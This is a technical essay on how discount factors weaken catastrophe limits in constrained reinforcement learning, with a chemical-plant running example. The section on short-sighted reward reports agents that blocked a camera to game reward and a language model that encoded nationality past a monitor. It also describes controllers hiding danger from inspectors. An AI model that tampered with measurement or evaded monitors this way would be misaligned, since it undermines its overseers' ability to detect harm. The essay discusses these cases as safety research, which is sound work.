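The argument becomes circular when the catastrophe is what stops the process. Suppose the plant has a hazard of 0.01 per step and never closes for any other reason, so it is certain to explode eventually. If an engineer sets γ = 0.99 because the plant survives each step with probability 0.99, the discounted cost is 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.50, which is half the true probability of an explosion.

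Estimating the stopping rate from a worse controller causes a larger error. In simulation, an untrained controller may crash after 100 steps on average, which suggests γ = 0.99. With that γ, a trained controller that is certain to crash at step 1,000 has a discounted cost of only 0.00004, so its crash is nearly ignored because a different controller crashed early. The estimate should therefore include only stops unrelated to the catastrophe.

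Switching a system off does not always stop the harm. If waste from the plant seeps into groundwater and poisons a well twenty years later, closing the plant in the meantime may not help. The stopping rate should therefore discount the harm only up to the time the seepage begins. A designer can do this by counting the harm at the step when it becomes unavoidable, weighted by its probability.

### Later correction by people

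People have more chances to find and fix a problem before it causes harm if the harm is a long way off. The philosopher Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, considers radiation that might escape in 400 years, by which time someone may have invented a countermeasure or a cure. He accepts this as a reason for less concern because it makes deaths less likely, but any deaths that did occur would matter just as much as deaths today.

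At γ = 0.99, B's explosion at step 1,000 has a weight of 0.000043, so a designer who uses the discount factor in this way is assuming a 99.996% chance that maintenance will prevent the explosion within 17 hours. If inspectors come once a week, their first visit is at step 10,080, more than six days after the explosion. The designer can instead work out the probability of detection from the actual inspection schedule and include it in the model directly.

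Harm that can be corrected after the event should be assigned a lower cost, regardless of when it happens. If a crew can clean up a spill in a day, that justifies a lower cost for the spill at step 10 or at step 10,000. Deaths from an explosion can't be corrected, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

Parfit also considers compensation as a reason for discounting. A small sum invested today could grow into full compensation for an injury in twenty years, so providing for a later injury costs less now. This reason applies only if someone will actually pay the compensation. Parfit gives the example of a policy that causes genetic deformities nobody can trace back to it. The victims will receive no compensation, yet a discount rate chosen with compensation in mind would still give later deformities less weight.

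The policy must also leave people able to intervene. Training rewards the plant's controller for output, which falls when an inspection halts production. The controller may therefore learn to keep its readings in the normal range while the wall gets thinner. A discount based on past rates of correction would then be wrong for the policy that training produces.

### Unreliable forecasts

Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they extend, so it seems reasonable to give distant outcomes less weight. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a version of this view against Parfit. It argues that a rational decision-maker should discount future utility to account for outcomes that do not depend on the model in use, and it derives the discount rate from the probability of those outcomes. The resulting rates tend to be lower than those economists infer from people's behaviour.

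Parfit replies to arguments from probability that the probability of a forecast is separate from the importance of the event, and that the two do not fall together at a fixed rate. Many predictions, including those about cumulative damage, are more likely to be true when they concern the further future. Nobody may know exactly when an overheated vessel will burst, but the forecast that it will have burst by step t becomes more likely to be true as t grows.

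Uncertainty can also raise the expected harm. Suppose a model estimates the probability of an explosion at 0.001, and the true probability is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of 0.01 and 0.0001 is about 0.005, or about five times the model's estimate. A designer who distrusts a forecast has good reason to widen its error bounds and check whether the upper bound exceeds the threshold. Multiplying the estimate by γᵗ instead always lowers it, as if the model could only overestimate the danger.

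Dewanto and Gallagher note a version of the argument specific to reinforcement learning, which is that a lower γ reduces the variance of policy gradient estimates, the noisy calculations an algorithm uses to update its policy. A lower γ also biases these estimates. The lower variance may justify the bias for reward, but for a catastrophe cost the bias always understates the danger, especially when the catastrophe is distant.

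### Pure time preference

Some people hold that later harm matters less simply because it is later, a view economists call pure time preference. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves, 2017) describes the standard framework, in which a planner multiplies the well-being at each time t by a factor Δ(t) and adds up the results. Pure time preference makes Δ(t) fall with t, but the framework also allows Δ(t) to equal 1 at every time.

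Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed no discounting of later enjoyments, a practice he called "ethically indefensible" and blamed on a weak imagination. His rule required uncomfortably high saving. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Later in the paper, he also worked out the case with a constant discount rate, and in an earlier talk he had discounted the future himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed a personal rate and the paper concerned a public one. The designer of a safety limit is usually in the public position, because other people bear the risk.

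Parfit rejects pure time preference, and he later argued against it with the economist Tyler Cowen in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). He points out that nobody proposes discounting harm by n percent per yard, although distance in space also correlates with many things that matter morally. If harm loses 1% of its weight with each year of delay, harm in 500 years has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066, and one death today counts for as much as 152 deaths then. At 5% a year, Parfit says, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 400 years. Compounding gives about 285 million, but the conclusion is still hard to accept.

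The best-known dispute over such numbers followed the Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Its overall discount rate was 1.4% a year. According to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), this was much lower than in traditional climate models, and the economist William Nordhaus attributed the review's radical conclusions to an extreme assumption about discounting. A formula named after Ramsey shows where the 1.4% comes from:

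discount rate = δ + η · g = 0.1% + 1 × 1.3%.

Here δ is the rate for time itself, g is the growth of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Most of Stern's rate therefore reflects an expectation that future people will be better off. Parfit replies to such arguments that the discount should then depend on wealth, since some of our successors may be poorer than we are. A catastrophe could make them poorer. Ramsey warned that a very low interest rate cannot adequately represent wars and earthquakes, because they destroy capital as well as the return on it.

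Stern's 0.1% a year represents the chance that humanity becomes extinct, so it is a stopping rate rather than pure time preference. It implies an extinction risk of about 9.5% per century. If that risk is independent of climate policy, it is a sound reason to count later crop losses slightly less, since there may be nobody left to suffer them. It does not justify giving less weight to an extinction that the policy itself would cause.

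Some economists defend higher rates by appealing to market prices, an approach that Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, distinguish from one based on ethics. The market argument is that money spent on preventing a late harm could earn a return elsewhere, so a project that yields less than the market rate wastes resources that might have helped future people more. This is a serious argument about money, but Parfit answers that it does not cover harms such as an injury or the loss of a landscape, where there was nothing to reinvest, and that a planner can count the lost returns directly.

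Another argument for discounting is that without it the present would have to make unlimited sacrifices for the future, as Ramsey's £300 illustrates. Parfit suggests limiting the sacrifice instead. He imagines that the same expense could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later. A discount rate can favour preventing the minor one, even though the sacrifice is equal. In a constrained problem, a designer who thinks that safety sacrifices too much reward can openly raise the limit d instead of hiding the concession in γ.

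Mogensen offers a more philosophical defence in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*. He notes that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate of pure time preference, but suggests that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons, such as the special concern people may have for those close to them. Parfit had already objected that such reasons do not extend to grave harms. A government may favour its own citizens in many ways, but it should not move nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. Mogensen discusses this objection at length, and it is the central one for a limit on catastrophe because the policy would inflict the harm, not merely fail to provide a benefit.

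In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's very low discount rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they supposed. He is also known for arguing that such uncertainty makes the effective rate decline over time. The mathematics resembles that of the uncertain stopping rate. If rates of 1% and 5% a year are equally likely, the average weight at 500 years is about 0.0033, which corresponds to a single rate of only 1.1%. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, Stern (2014) later accused many participants in the debate of serious analytical errors, partly because they paid too little attention to the size of the possible damage. Greaves also notes that the standard framework focuses on marginal changes, whereas a catastrophe would be a large one.

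An engineer can judge a typical γ without settling this dispute, because the disputed rates are annual. Even a discount of 10% a year is equivalent to a γ of about 0.9999998 per minute. With d = 0.001, a limit based on that rate would rule out an explosion that was certain to happen at any time in the first 65 years. With γ = 0.99 per minute, the same threshold would allow a certain explosion after eleven and a half hours.

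### A checklist for a particular system

- What could end operation apart from the catastrophe, and how often does it happen? Use 1 minus that probability per step as γ. If the rate is uncertain, average the weights over the plausible rates.
- Would the stopping rate be the same under every policy that training could produce? If a policy can avoid or delay the stop, a constant γ is not justified.
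- Can harm arrive after the system has stopped? If so, charge the cost when the harm becomes unavoidable.
- Can people prevent the harm or repair it, and does the policy leave them able to? Put the chance of prevention and the value of repair into the model, using the actual inspection schedule.
- Is the forecast unreliable? Compare an upper bound on the probability with the threshold, at full weight.
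- Is lateness the only reason left? Convert γ to an annual rate and ask whether the people at risk would accept it. If they would not, the harm should have the same weight at every step.

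## Tightening the threshold or giving the cost its own discount factor

Many training algorithms accept only a discounted cost. A designer who has to use such an algorithm can still get a guarantee about undiscounted risk, either by lowering the threshold d or by moving the cost's discount factor closer to 1. In both cases, the designer has to specify H, the number of steps the guarantee must cover, and δ, the largest acceptable probability of a catastrophe within those steps.

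### Converting the threshold to a fixed horizon

If the catastrophe happens at step T, the discounted cost is E[γᵀ]. Every run in which it happens by step H adds at least γᴴ to this average, and every other run adds at least 0. Therefore

E[γᵀ] ≥ γᴴ · P(T ≤ H), and a policy that meets the constraint has P(T ≤ H) ≤ d / γᴴ.

To guarantee that the probability of failure by step H is at most δ, the designer sets the threshold d to δγᴴ. Any larger threshold would allow a policy that fails exactly at step H with probability slightly above δ.

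Over short horizons the change is modest. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, a guarantee for 100 steps needs d = 0.00037. For 1,000 steps it needs 0.000000043, which is far below the error of most critics. For 100,000 steps, or 69 days of running the chemical plant, d is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴⁰. The smallest positive number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can store is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the computer rounds this threshold to zero, which a plant with any risk can't meet.

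A tightened threshold is also very strict about early failures. The limit for 1,000 steps allows an immediate explosion with a probability of 4.3 × 10⁻⁸, although the designer was willing to accept 0.001. It allows a steady hazard of about 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step, which over 1,000 steps adds up to a risk about 2,300 times smaller than 0.001. Tightening is therefore practical only if H is at most a few times 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

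Paternain and colleagues prove the same result in another form. They put a lower limit on the discounted sum of the probabilities of being safe, whose largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ). A limit of (1 − δ)/(1 − γ) seems natural, and every policy that stays safe forever with probability 1 − δ meets it, but so do some policies that are less safe. They therefore add a slack term, ε:

Σ γᵗ P(state t is safe) ≥ (1 − δ + ε) / (1 − γ), with ε = δ[1 − γᴴ(1 − γ)].

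With this ε, the right-hand side equals 1/(1 − γ) − δγᴴ. Subtracting both sides from 1/(1 − γ) gives

Σ γᵗ P(state t is unsafe) ≤ δγᴴ,

which is the threshold derived above. Their Theorem 2 states that any policy meeting this limit stays safe through step H with probability at least 1 − δ.

The discounted sum counts every unsafe step, so it also covers harm from which the system recovers. If the unsafe state is absorbing, this makes the limit stricter than necessary. A plant that explodes at step T incurs a cost at every step from then on, for a total of γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + … = γᵀ/(1 − γ), so a threshold of δγᴴ/(1 − γ) is enough for the guarantee. At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times looser than δγᴴ. Before choosing d, an engineer should check whether the code counts a failure once or at every step from then on.

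The theorem also guarantees that some policy meets the limit if there is a policy whose probability of ever being unsafe is at most γᴴ(1 − γ)δ. For 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, that bound is 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the cost occurs only once, a lifetime risk of γᴴδ is low enough, because the discounted cost is never larger than the probability of ever failing. Even then, a risk limit of one in a thousand over 17 hours is guaranteed to be achievable only if the plant can run for its whole life with a risk below one in 23 million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a suitable policy may exist even if the condition isn't met, but the designer would have to find that out by training.

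Tightening the threshold also lowers reward. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) bounds this loss for undiscounted costs over a fixed episode. It compares the best policy under a direct limit on the probability of leaving the safe set with the best policy under a tightened limit on the expected share of unsafe steps. Their rewards differ by at most about λδ, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the tightened problem.

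Their argument also applies to the discounted threshold. If the class of policies is rich enough, lowering d from δ to δγᴴ reduces reward by at most λ(δ − δγᴴ), with λ evaluated at the lower threshold. This bound is small only where risk can be reduced with little loss of reward. If removing the last one-in-a-million risk requires closing the plant, λ is very large.

### Matching the cost's discount factor to the horizon

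An algorithm that trains separate critics for reward and cost can use a different discount factor for each. Call them γ_r and γ_c. A simple choice is 1 − γ_c = 1/H. The weight of a catastrophe at step H is then (1 − 1/H)ᴴ, which is close to 1/e, or 0.37, for any long horizon. The conversion formula gives

d = δγ_cᴴ ≈ δ/e.

The table shows how γ_c affects a guarantee of δ = 0.001 over 100,000 steps. The last column gives the factor by which the threshold is too strict for a failure at step 0.

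| γ_c | Weight of a failure at step 100,000 | Threshold needed | Times too strict for an immediate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴⁰ | 3 × 10⁴³⁶ |
| 0.999 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.9999 | 0.000045 | 0.000000045 | 22,000 |
| 0.99999 | 0.37 | 0.00037 | 2.7 |
| 0.999999 | 0.90 | 0.00090 | 1.1 |

With γ_c = 0.99999, the threshold is an ordinary size again and is at most about 2.7 times too strict for failures within the horizon. Raising γ_c further removes most of the remaining excess strictness but makes the cost critic converge about ten times more slowly.

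The three example policies are also in the correct order again. Policy A, with its small early risk, has a discounted cost of about 0.002. Policy C, with its steady hazard, has 0.50, and policy B, which is certain to explode at step 1,000, has 0.99. All three exceed the threshold of 0.00037, as they should, because even A is twice as risky as the designer allows.

The choice of 1 − γ_c = 1/H also has a direct interpretation. As before, the discounted cost is the expected undiscounted cost up to a random last step N, if the run ends with probability 1 − γ_c after each step:

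E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_N] = Σ γ_cᵗ E[cₜ].

Such a run lasts 1/(1 − γ_c) steps on average, so the designer measures the expected harm over a run whose random length averages H steps.

Paternain and colleagues state this identity with an extra factor of 1 − γ on the right. They mistakenly weight the cost at step t by (1 − γ)γᵗ, the probability that the run ends exactly then, instead of γᵗ, the probability that it lasts at least that long. If every step has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, the run averages 100 steps and the expected total is 100, but their formula gives 1. Theorem 2 does not depend on the identity, but an engineer who used their version to set a threshold at this γ would permit 100 times the intended harm.

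Failures after step H still count, with a weight that shrinks slowly. An explosion that is certain to happen at step 200,000 has a discounted cost of 0.14 at γ_c = 0.99999, so the constraint forbids it, even though the guarantee covers only the first 100,000 steps. The constraint stops forbidding such an explosion at about step 790,000, or 18 months into the plant's operation, and in general at about step H · (1 + ln(1/δ)). If the owner decides to run the plant for longer than planned, the designer has to choose γ_c and d again.

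Current methods already allow a separate discount factor for the cost, γ_c, but their theoretical guarantees weaken as it approaches 1. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues. Its bound on how far one update can overshoot the limit keeps the factor from the earlier bound, now γ_c/(1 − γ_c)², which is about ten billion at γ_c = 0.99999. Tangri and Calliess note that a smaller trust region, which limits how much one update may change the policy, can offset this growth. Keeping the bound as tight at γ_c = 0.99999 as it is at 0.99 would require a trust region about a trillion times smaller.

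Tangri and Calliess also use a different constraint, which limits the probability that a run's discounted cost exceeds a level ℓ. For a one-time catastrophe, this makes the conversion to a fixed horizon exact. A catastrophe at step T gives the run a cost of γ_cᵀ, which exceeds γ_cᴴ if and only if T is less than H. Setting ℓ = γ_cᴴ therefore limits the probability of failing before step H, without being too strict about early failures.

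Their algorithm gives up this advantage because it enforces the limit through Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of the cost. The condition becomes

(1/δ − 1) · variance ≤ (ℓ − mean)².

If the plant may explode at step 0 with a small probability p, the variance is about p, and the condition is roughly p ≤ δℓ². With ℓ = 1/e, this limits p to about 0.14δ, which is 7.4 times too strict. The variance-based method suits costs that build up over many steps, where strict limits make simpler estimates unstable. For a single catastrophe, the plain threshold of δ/e is less overly strict.

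### How the price of harm changes over time

Raising γ_c alone changes the behaviour that is optimal. At a price of λ on cost, the algorithm maximises the discounted reward minus λ times the discounted cost, which can be written as

Σ γ_rᵗ · [rₜ − λ(γ_c/γ_r)ᵗ cₜ].

The penalty weight on harm at step t is therefore λ(γ_c/γ_r)ᵗ. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c at or very near 1, it is about 23,000 times as large after 1,000 steps as at the start.

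Suppose that running the plant hot yields one extra unit a minute and adds 0.0001 to the probability of an explosion in that minute. This example ignores the production lost after an explosion. At λ = 5,000, the penalty for the risk is half a unit at step 0, so running hot is worthwhile. By step 70, reward has lost half its weight and harm almost none, so the penalty has doubled relative to reward and running hot is no longer worthwhile. The best plan therefore runs hot for 70 minutes and cool from then on, which places the permitted risks early, when they yield the most discounted reward.

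If the cost discount factor γ_c is lower than the reward discount factor γ_r, harm counts for less relative to reward as time passes. With γ_c = 0.99 and γ_r = 0.999, the relative weight of harm at step 1,000 is about 1/8,500 of its initial value, and the best plan becomes steadily riskier.

Neither plan is possible for a memoryless policy, one that responds only to the current state and has no clock. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows more generally that when an objective mixes several discount factors, every memoryless policy may fall short of the best result by some fixed amount, even if there are finitely many states and actions and the policy can choose actions at random. But such finite problems always have an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time, and after some step it depends only on the state.

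*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) extends this to constraints. If any policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy follows a fixed, non-random rule from some step onward. Before that step it may randomise, but this adds no more extra actions in total than there are constraints. With a single safety limit, the policy therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one situation. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives an algorithm for optimising one discounted sum subject to a limit on another with a different discount factor, which is the case that concerns a safety designer.

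*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007), a student report supervised by Shwartz, explains why the policy settles. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest discounted reward any policy can earn, and let m be the smallest increase in priced cost that a single departure from the safest action can cause. Once (γ_r/γ_c)ᵗ · R is less than m, no gain in reward can make up for the smallest lapse in safety. From then on, an optimal policy chooses only among the safest actions and uses reward only to break ties between them.

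Discounting cost more slowly than reward can make it optimal to shut a plant permanently. Suppose that even cool running has a hazard of 0.00000001 a minute, that only a shutdown is free of risk, and that R is 100 units. At λ = 5,000, m is 0.00005. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.99999, the condition holds from about step 1,450, so every optimal policy has closed the plant for good after little more than a day. This is unacceptable to anyone who wants a working plant, and it is optimal only because production a day ahead has about half a millionth of its present weight. A designer who raises γ_c should therefore consider raising γ_r as well. If both are 0.99999, the weight of harm relative to reward stays constant and a memoryless policy can be optimal again, though learning about reward would be slower.

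A designer who keeps separate discount factors for reward and cost can let the policy depend on the time step. Carmon adds the step number to the state and multiplies the reward at step t by (γ_r/γ_c)ᵗ. The result is an ordinary problem with γ_c as its only discount factor, so any standard method can handle it in principle.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what can go wrong without a clock. His example is an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Four plans have these values:

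| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day the agent makes the same calculation and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

A controller that replans every minute with a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ would treat the plant the same way. Its best plan is always to run hot now and cool later, so it runs hot every minute. At a hazard of 0.0001 a minute, the plant is almost certain to explode within 100,000 minutes. Adjusting λ during training offers some protection, because the measured cost of the controller's actual behaviour is far above the threshold and the algorithm raises λ until the controller runs cool. Fixing λ in advance removes that protection, as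 does measuring the cost of the plan instead of the actual behaviour.

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, to rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and to rank tomorrow's actions the same way today as tomorrow. If the objectives can have any discount factors, no memoryless way of combining them meets all these requirements. He solves this by adding one number per objective to the state, the running product of the ratio of that objective's discount factor to the combined one. This has the same effect as the clock and also works when the discount factors vary with the state.

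He also points out the drawback that the preferences of the first moment then govern all later ones. One of his alternatives resets the running numbers every N steps, which is dangerous for a safety limit. If the plant's controller did this every 1,000 minutes, it would run hot for the first 70 minutes of each period. Over 100,000 minutes, those hot stretches alone would give about a 50% chance of an explosion.

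Taking γ_c all the way to 1 would mean combining discounted reward with a long-run average of cost. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, regard two discount factors, with the one for the long-term goal close to 1, as more natural and easier to work with. One reason is that an optimal policy may not exist when a discounted sum is combined with a long-run average, as *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* found. Feinberg and Shwartz also warn that a problem with mixed discount factors cannot in general be interpreted as one with several different lifetimes. The random life of H steps is therefore a sound interpretation of the cost constraint alone, but not of the whole problem.

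### Short-sighted reward with far-sighted cost

Some designers may want a low discount factor for reward because long-range planning for reward can be dangerous. A system trained to maximise reward over many steps may learn to interfere with how people measure its performance. If it maximises only immediate reward, it gains nothing from setting up such interference in advance. A high discount factor for the cost could still give weight to late catastrophes.

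Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed the short-sighted half of this combination in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The learner maximises only the reward for its current action, as if γ_r were 0. That reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Foresight therefore comes from plans the overseer understands, not from whatever strategy happened to earn the most reward.

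In one test of MONA, a simulated agent has to push a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the block going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view can push in a second block and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while agents trained with MONA did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the result. Agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with ideal approval.

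In another test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, without alerting a monitor that looked for mentions of it. The model's decisions did not depend on nationality when it was trained with MONA.

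Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, and that it removes an incentive to cheat without guaranteeing good behaviour. It can also reduce performance, because the learner misses good strategies that the overseer does not recognise. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but thought it might already be needed where even rare, disguised failures of an important safety property would be intolerable and the monitor could miss some.

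MONA has no cost signal or constraint, so these results do not show that short-sighted reward works together with far-sighted cost. Adding such a cost may also remove MONA's benefits. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because nothing after the current step enters its objective. A far-sighted cost puts later steps back into the objective. If the camera counted accidents instead of blocks, a learner with γ_c = 0.99999 would have an incentive to block the camera, because unrecorded accidents would not add to the measured cost.

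Another result from the loan test supports this concern. The hidden hints about nationality returned when the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each summary. A cost critic trained on recorded harm also passes information about outcomes back to earlier actions. A designer could avoid this by having the overseer forecast the harm and include it in the approval. That would keep MONA's guarantee, but the limit would depend on the overseer's judgement rather than bound a measured probability. Alternatively, the designer could keep the critic and place the harm sensors where the system cannot reach them.

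Discounting future reward heavily also weakens the controller's incentive to avoid explosions. An explosion ends production, so it lowers the total reward when future output counts. At γ_r = 0 future output doesn't count, so only the cost constraint discourages explosions.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a hard cut-off after M steps for designers who want a reward horizon between one step and the whole episode. The cut-off excludes all reward beyond M steps from the objective, whereas a discount factor gradually reduces the influence of later reward. In the camera test, tampering became more common as M grew, but performance also tended to improve. With very noisy approval, some horizons longer than one step still gave good results without tampering.

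### Weights that fall more slowly

The designer can also replace γᵗ with a weight that shrinks more slowly, such as w(t) = 1/(1 + 0.01t). This weight corresponds to an uncertain stopping rate that averages 0.01 per step.

The conversion to a fixed horizon works for any weight that never increases, with d = δ · w(H). To guarantee 0.001 over 100,000 steps, d must be about 0.000001. The same threshold then limits the probability of a catastrophe to 0.000011 over the first 1,000 steps and to 0.01 over the first million, so one number gives a sensible limit at many time scales. A catastrophe that is certain to happen meets the threshold only if it is at least about 100 million steps away, or 190 years for the plant. The limit on an immediate failure is about 370 times stricter than with γ_c = 0.99999. However, the weights have no finite sum, so a small leak that never stops has an infinite cost,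 and the measure suits only harm that happens once.

The main difficulty is learning. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that under such weights the discount from one step to the next approaches 1 as time passes. In this example, it rises from 0.990 at step 0 to 0.9991 at step 1,000. As a result, the Bellman update is no longer a contraction over an infinite horizon. The best policy also depends on the time, as it does with two discount factors. Carmon gives an example with a steadily falling weight in which every optimal policy keeps changing forever.

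For a known, finite horizon, Moghimi and colleagues solve the problem by working backwards from the last step, with a policy that takes the time as an input. In their experiments, this earned more reward than an earlier method that ignored the time. For an infinite horizon, they use the chosen weights up to a planning horizon, then switch to ordinary exponential discounting and a fixed policy, and they bound the resulting loss.

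The switch should come no earlier than the end of the period that the guarantee has to cover. If the plant's controller switched at step 1,000 and kept the factor of 0.9991 from then on, an explosion at step 100,000 would have a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁰ instead of 0.001.

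## Limiting the long-run average cost

The average cost, J_c, gives every step the same weight and stays finite even if harm keeps recurring forever. A simple limit links it to the discounted cost:

(1 − γ) × discounted cost → average cost, as γ → 1.

The factor 1 − γ makes the discount weights add up to 1, so the left-hand side is also a cost per step, weighted towards the early steps. The weights become more even as γ approaches 1. Suppose a plant runs cleanly for 1,000 steps and then leaks at every step forever, at a cost of 1 per leaking step. Its average cost is 1. The left-hand side is γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 0.000043 at γ = 0.99, 0.37 at 0.999 and 0.90 at 0.9999. At γ = 0.99 the measure is therefore almost zero, even though the plant leaks forever after its first 17 hours. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) point out in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit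 on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding limit on average cost.

In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) argue for average constraints on the grounds that discounting favours policies that are "short-term safe but not long-term". Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, write that an average puts current and future rewards "on the same footing". They give the example of a wireless sensor that must send as many packets as possible while keeping its average power use within a limit. The sensor can queue packets until the channel improves, and a wasted unit of power counts the same in the tenth year as on the first day. The designer of such a limit does not have to choose a discount factor or a final step.

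Training with γ very close to 1 may not be a workable substitute for limiting the long-run average cost. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, cite reports that leading algorithms typically break down when γ gets too close to 1, and they train on the average directly instead.

A policy that changes over time may have no long-run average cost. If safe and unsafe stretches alternate and each is twice as long as the last, the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, covers this case by limiting the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, which is about 2/3 in this example.

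### How ACPO limits the average

ACPO adapts Constrained Policy Optimization, the 2017 algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, which rests on a guaranteed minimum for how much one update improves the policy. Multiplying that guarantee by 1 − γ converts it to a value per step:

average advantage − 2ε · D · γ/(1 − γ).

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the old policy's usual behaviour in the same state. D is the average distance between the action probabilities of the two policies, and ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. Zhang and Ross proved that the guaranteed minimum falls to minus infinity as γ approaches 1, even though the true change in average reward stays finite. The 2017 guarantee on cost becomes meaningless for the same reason.

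A usable guarantee needs a measure of future cost that stays finite without discounting. Both papers use the bias, the expected total of (cₜ − J_c) from a given state onwards. Suppose a plant averages 0.05 leaks a minute, and a worn seal will probably cause three leaks in the next 20 minutes, when one would be normal. If everything is normal after that, the bias of the worn-seal state is 2. The critic learns it by the update

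new V(s) = c − J_c + E[V(next state)].

Adding the same constant to every V gives another solution, but the constant cancels when the algorithm compares actions.

The change in average cost from one policy to the next equals the average cost advantage over the states the new policy visits. Nobody knows those states until the new policy has run, so the algorithm uses the states the old policy visited. The resulting error depends on how much the update changes the share of time the system spends in each state. Zhang and Ross bound this change by (κ − 1) · D, where κ is Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random according to how often the system visits it. This number is the same for every starting state.

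The new guarantee replaces γ/(1 − γ) with κ − 1, which is finite but can still be large. If a plant breaks down with probability 0.00001 a minute and repairs take a week on average, κ − 1 is about 9,200, roughly the value of γ/(1 − γ) at γ = 0.9999. When breakdowns are rare and repairs are slow, the guarantee supports only very small updates.

Agnihotri and colleagues replace κ − 1 with a smaller constant, calculated from the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, but their constant is too small. Suppose a sound plant starts leaking with probability 0.01 a minute. A leak stops by itself with probability 0.01 a minute, and a repair ordered by the controller always stops it. The old policy orders this repair in 1% of leaking minutes, and the new policy never does. The share of time spent leaking rises from 0.334 to 0.5, a shift of 0.166. The ACPO lemma allows a shift of at most 0.024, while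 the bound of Zhang and Ross allows 0.167. ACPO's guarantee on how far one update can overshoot the limit depends on this lemma, so a designer should not rely on that guarantee. The working algorithm never computes the constant, and the mistake does not affect the experiments.

At each update, ACPO looks for the policy with the largest average reward advantage that satisfies two conditions:

- current average cost + average cost advantage ≤ d, and
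- average divergence from the old policy ≤ the size of the trust region.

The discounted version in *CSPO* multiplies the cost advantage by 1/(1 − γ). The average version has no such factor, so d is the permitted cost per step. ACPO uses linear approximations for reward and cost and a quadratic one for the divergence, then solves the resulting small problem with Lagrange multipliers that it recomputes each time.

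When no policy within the trust region meets the limit, ACPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost, as the 2017 algorithm does, but it also gives a quarter of the weight to lowering the reward. Agnihotri and colleagues justify this by saying that in their test tasks, a policy that earns less also violates the constraint less. The same step could needlessly reduce output in a plant where the danger has little to do with production.

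### The experiments

The tests used four kinds of simulated task. In Gather, an agent collects green balls and should avoid red ones. In Circle, it earns reward for moving in a circle, which must not be too wide. In Grid, a controller sets the traffic lights of a three-by-three road network to let as many cars through as possible, and no light should stay red for more than five seconds. In Bottleneck, the controller steers some of the vehicles in merging traffic and should not hold the others at low speed for more than ten seconds.

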